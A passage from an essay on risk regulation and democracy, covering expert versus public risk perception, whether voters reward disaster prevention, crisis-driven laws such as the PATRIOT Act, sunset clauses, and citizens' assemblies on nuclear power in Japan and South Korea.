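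Sunstein accepted that considerations such as consent and fairness matter but doubted that they explain most disagreements between the public and experts. Slovic's participants did not raise these considerations themselves, and they may have rated a hazard badly on them because they already thought it deadly, an objection Sjöberg also made. Some rankings are also hard to explain by consent or fairness. Of 90 hazards, the public ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th, though people choose both.

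Sunstein preferred an explanation from the political scientist Howard Margolis, who thought that people often notice a danger but overlook the benefits of accepting it. For example, parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, although experts considered the risk small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, many parents changed their minds. Their values probably stayed the same during those weeks, but they had learned how disruptive removal would be.

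Consent is also a matter of degree. Nobody has to fly, but many people would lose their jobs if they stopped driving, and smokers who want to quit may be addicted. Sunstein suggested asking instead whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it.

Officials can include some of these values in their calculations. When the Environmental Protection Agency analysed limits on arsenic in drinking water, it tested the effect of raising the value of the benefits by 7% because people had not chosen the risk and could not control it. This answers the criticism that experts can count only deaths, though someone still has to decide how large the increase should be and why.

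The experts need checking too. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry considered chemicals much safer than toxicologists in government or universities did. This is a reason to let outsiders question toxicologists, but not a reason to ignore them, because the gap between toxicologists and the public was far larger. Senator Joe Biden went further at Stephen Breyer's 1994 Supreme Court confirmation hearing, calling it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that Americans would change their cultural values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis.

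### Do voters reward prevention?

Waiting until the public is calm makes sense only if governments deal with dangers reasonably well in calm periods. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters give presidents little reason to do so. The study compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

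Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, gained no detectable votes. Relief gained votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for public work such as clearing debris.

Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in one four-year election cycle, though their margin of error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. They assumed that the benefit is worth about a third less in each later cycle, because flood defences wear out and money spent now could have earned interest. On that assumption, a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in total. The government nevertheless spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness,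 compared with $3.05 billion on relief. Additional spending might save less per dollar, since officials may already fund the most urgent projects.

Voters may ignore prevention because they don't value it or because they never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short favour the second explanation in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

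Supporting an imaginary governor has no real consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention before voters in general elections, and 82% passed, compared with 75% of all such referendums. With only 11 measures, that gap amounts to less than one referendum, but the high pass rate suggests voters will pay for prevention when asked directly.

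The two studies are compatible because Gilens and colleagues told participants what each governor had done, while real voters rarely learn about a flood that didn't happen. Research that Gilens and colleagues cite also found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so legislators may not bother to publicise prevention. This explanation fits less well with Healy and Malhotra's finding that even the largest preparedness projects, which should have been easier to notice, earned no reward from voters. However, Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage.

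A more pessimistic claim is that voters punish politicians for events nobody could have prevented. In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and beach resorts lost business. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points of the vote in the state's beach counties that November, and about ten in two beach towns.

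Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall disputed this in 2018. They matched every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States with county results from presidential elections between 1872 and 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey estimate shrank when they analyzed the data in other reasonable ways, and part of the drop in the towns came from boundary changes. The same method also often produced similar "effects" in states and years with no attacks. Achen and Bartels replied that most shark attacks do not devastate a local economy, so pooling them all hides the effect of those that do. They may be right, but their claim then rests largely on one state in one election, which is poor evidence that voters in general are irrational.

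If voters do not reward prevention, the weeks after a disaster may be the only time when politicians gain from acting. In that case, fear partly corrects a failure of ordinary politics. Another response is to tie prevention to relief, which voters do reward. In 2018 Congress allowed the federal disaster agency to set aside for prevention an amount equal to 6% of its estimated spending on certain disaster grants. In April 2025 the agency moved to end the main programme funded this way, and about 20 states sued to keep it.

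### When a disaster breaks a deadlock

A disaster can overcome industry opposition as well as neglect. A well-organised industry can block a law that most people want, because each company has much to lose while each voter has little to gain. Campaigns built on vivid examples can help the majority by "overcoming public torpor", as Kuran and Sunstein put it.

The United States had been debating a stronger food and drug law since 1933, against opposition from drug makers. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the law in June 1938, and also required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

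That law addressed a proven danger and followed five years of argument, so grief over the deaths hardly counts against its legitimacy. But it is hard to show that a majority wanted it from the start, because reliable opinion polls barely existed in 1933. In cases where polls do exist, a disaster doesn't always help the majority get its way. Large majorities of Americans supported background checks on all gun sales before and after the Sandy Hook shooting, and the Senate bill still failed. Mass shootings have also led Republican legislatures to loosen gun laws. After a disaster, the group that is ready to act has a better chance of changing the law, and that group may be the majority or a well-organised minority.

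A crisis law therefore has a better claim to legitimacy if, before the event, most people supported it and opponents had time to make their case, and if the final text resembles what legislators had debated. Parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law of October 2001, don't meet the last condition. The House Judiciary Committee had approved a version with more safeguards by 36 votes to 0. House leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's, and the House passed the new text the same day, before most members could have read it.

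### Sunset clauses and compulsory reviews

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so they can act while people are afraid and decide again later. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

The two provisions that remained temporary show how a sunset can help. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of them to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. That provision was due to expire in June 2015, which put pressure on Congress to act, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date had achieved little until legislators and the public learned how the government was using the law. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on renewing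 them.

British experience is also mixed. After bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974, Parliament passed an anti-terrorism act within days and limited it to six months. Governments renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of March 2020 ended after two years, as planned. That act also required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. At the first vote, in September 2020, members had 90 minutes for debate, could not amend the act, and renewed it by 330 votes to 24. Such a review gives legislators little chance to fix a law that is only partly wrong.

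Sunset clauses also help a law's opponents, who can end it by blocking its renewal instead of winning a majority to repeal it. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep it. A sunset is therefore a good safeguard on new police powers, whose targets often have few defenders. It is riskier for a rule that restrains a powerful industry, because the industry can wait for public attention to fade.

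### Citizens' assemblies

Sunstein points out that when like-minded people deliberate about a danger, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to avoid this by choosing members largely at random and giving them balanced information and access to experts on both sides.

Two countries used the method to decide the future of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In August 2012 Japan brought 285 people together for a weekend. When organisers first telephoned them, 33% favoured ending nuclear power by 2030. The share was 41% when they arrived with their briefing materials and 47% after the discussions. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of 471 whether to finish two half-built reactors. At first 37% wanted to finish them, 28% wanted to stop, and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and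 a final weekend of discussion, 59.5% voted to finish them, though a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

Support for ending nuclear power did not fall among the Japanese participants after the discussions, which suggests that their fear was not simply a mistake that information could correct. They may still have overestimated the danger, or they may have placed a high value on avoiding another evacuation. But they had heard the case for nuclear power, so officials had less reason to dismiss their view as panic.

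Neither assembly could bind elected politicians. South Korea's president had campaigned against the reactors but accepted the panel's verdict. Japan's government adopted a goal of ending nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but the party that won the election that December abandoned the goal. Dropping the goal was still democratic, because millions of voters have a stronger claim to decide than an assembly of 285 people.

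Assemblies are also slow. South Korea's process took about three months, while New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms in less than four weeks. An assembly would be more practical before a vote to renew a temporary law than before the emergency vote. By then its members could examine how officials had used the law, and their conclusions would give legislators some direct evidence of what people want once they know the facts.
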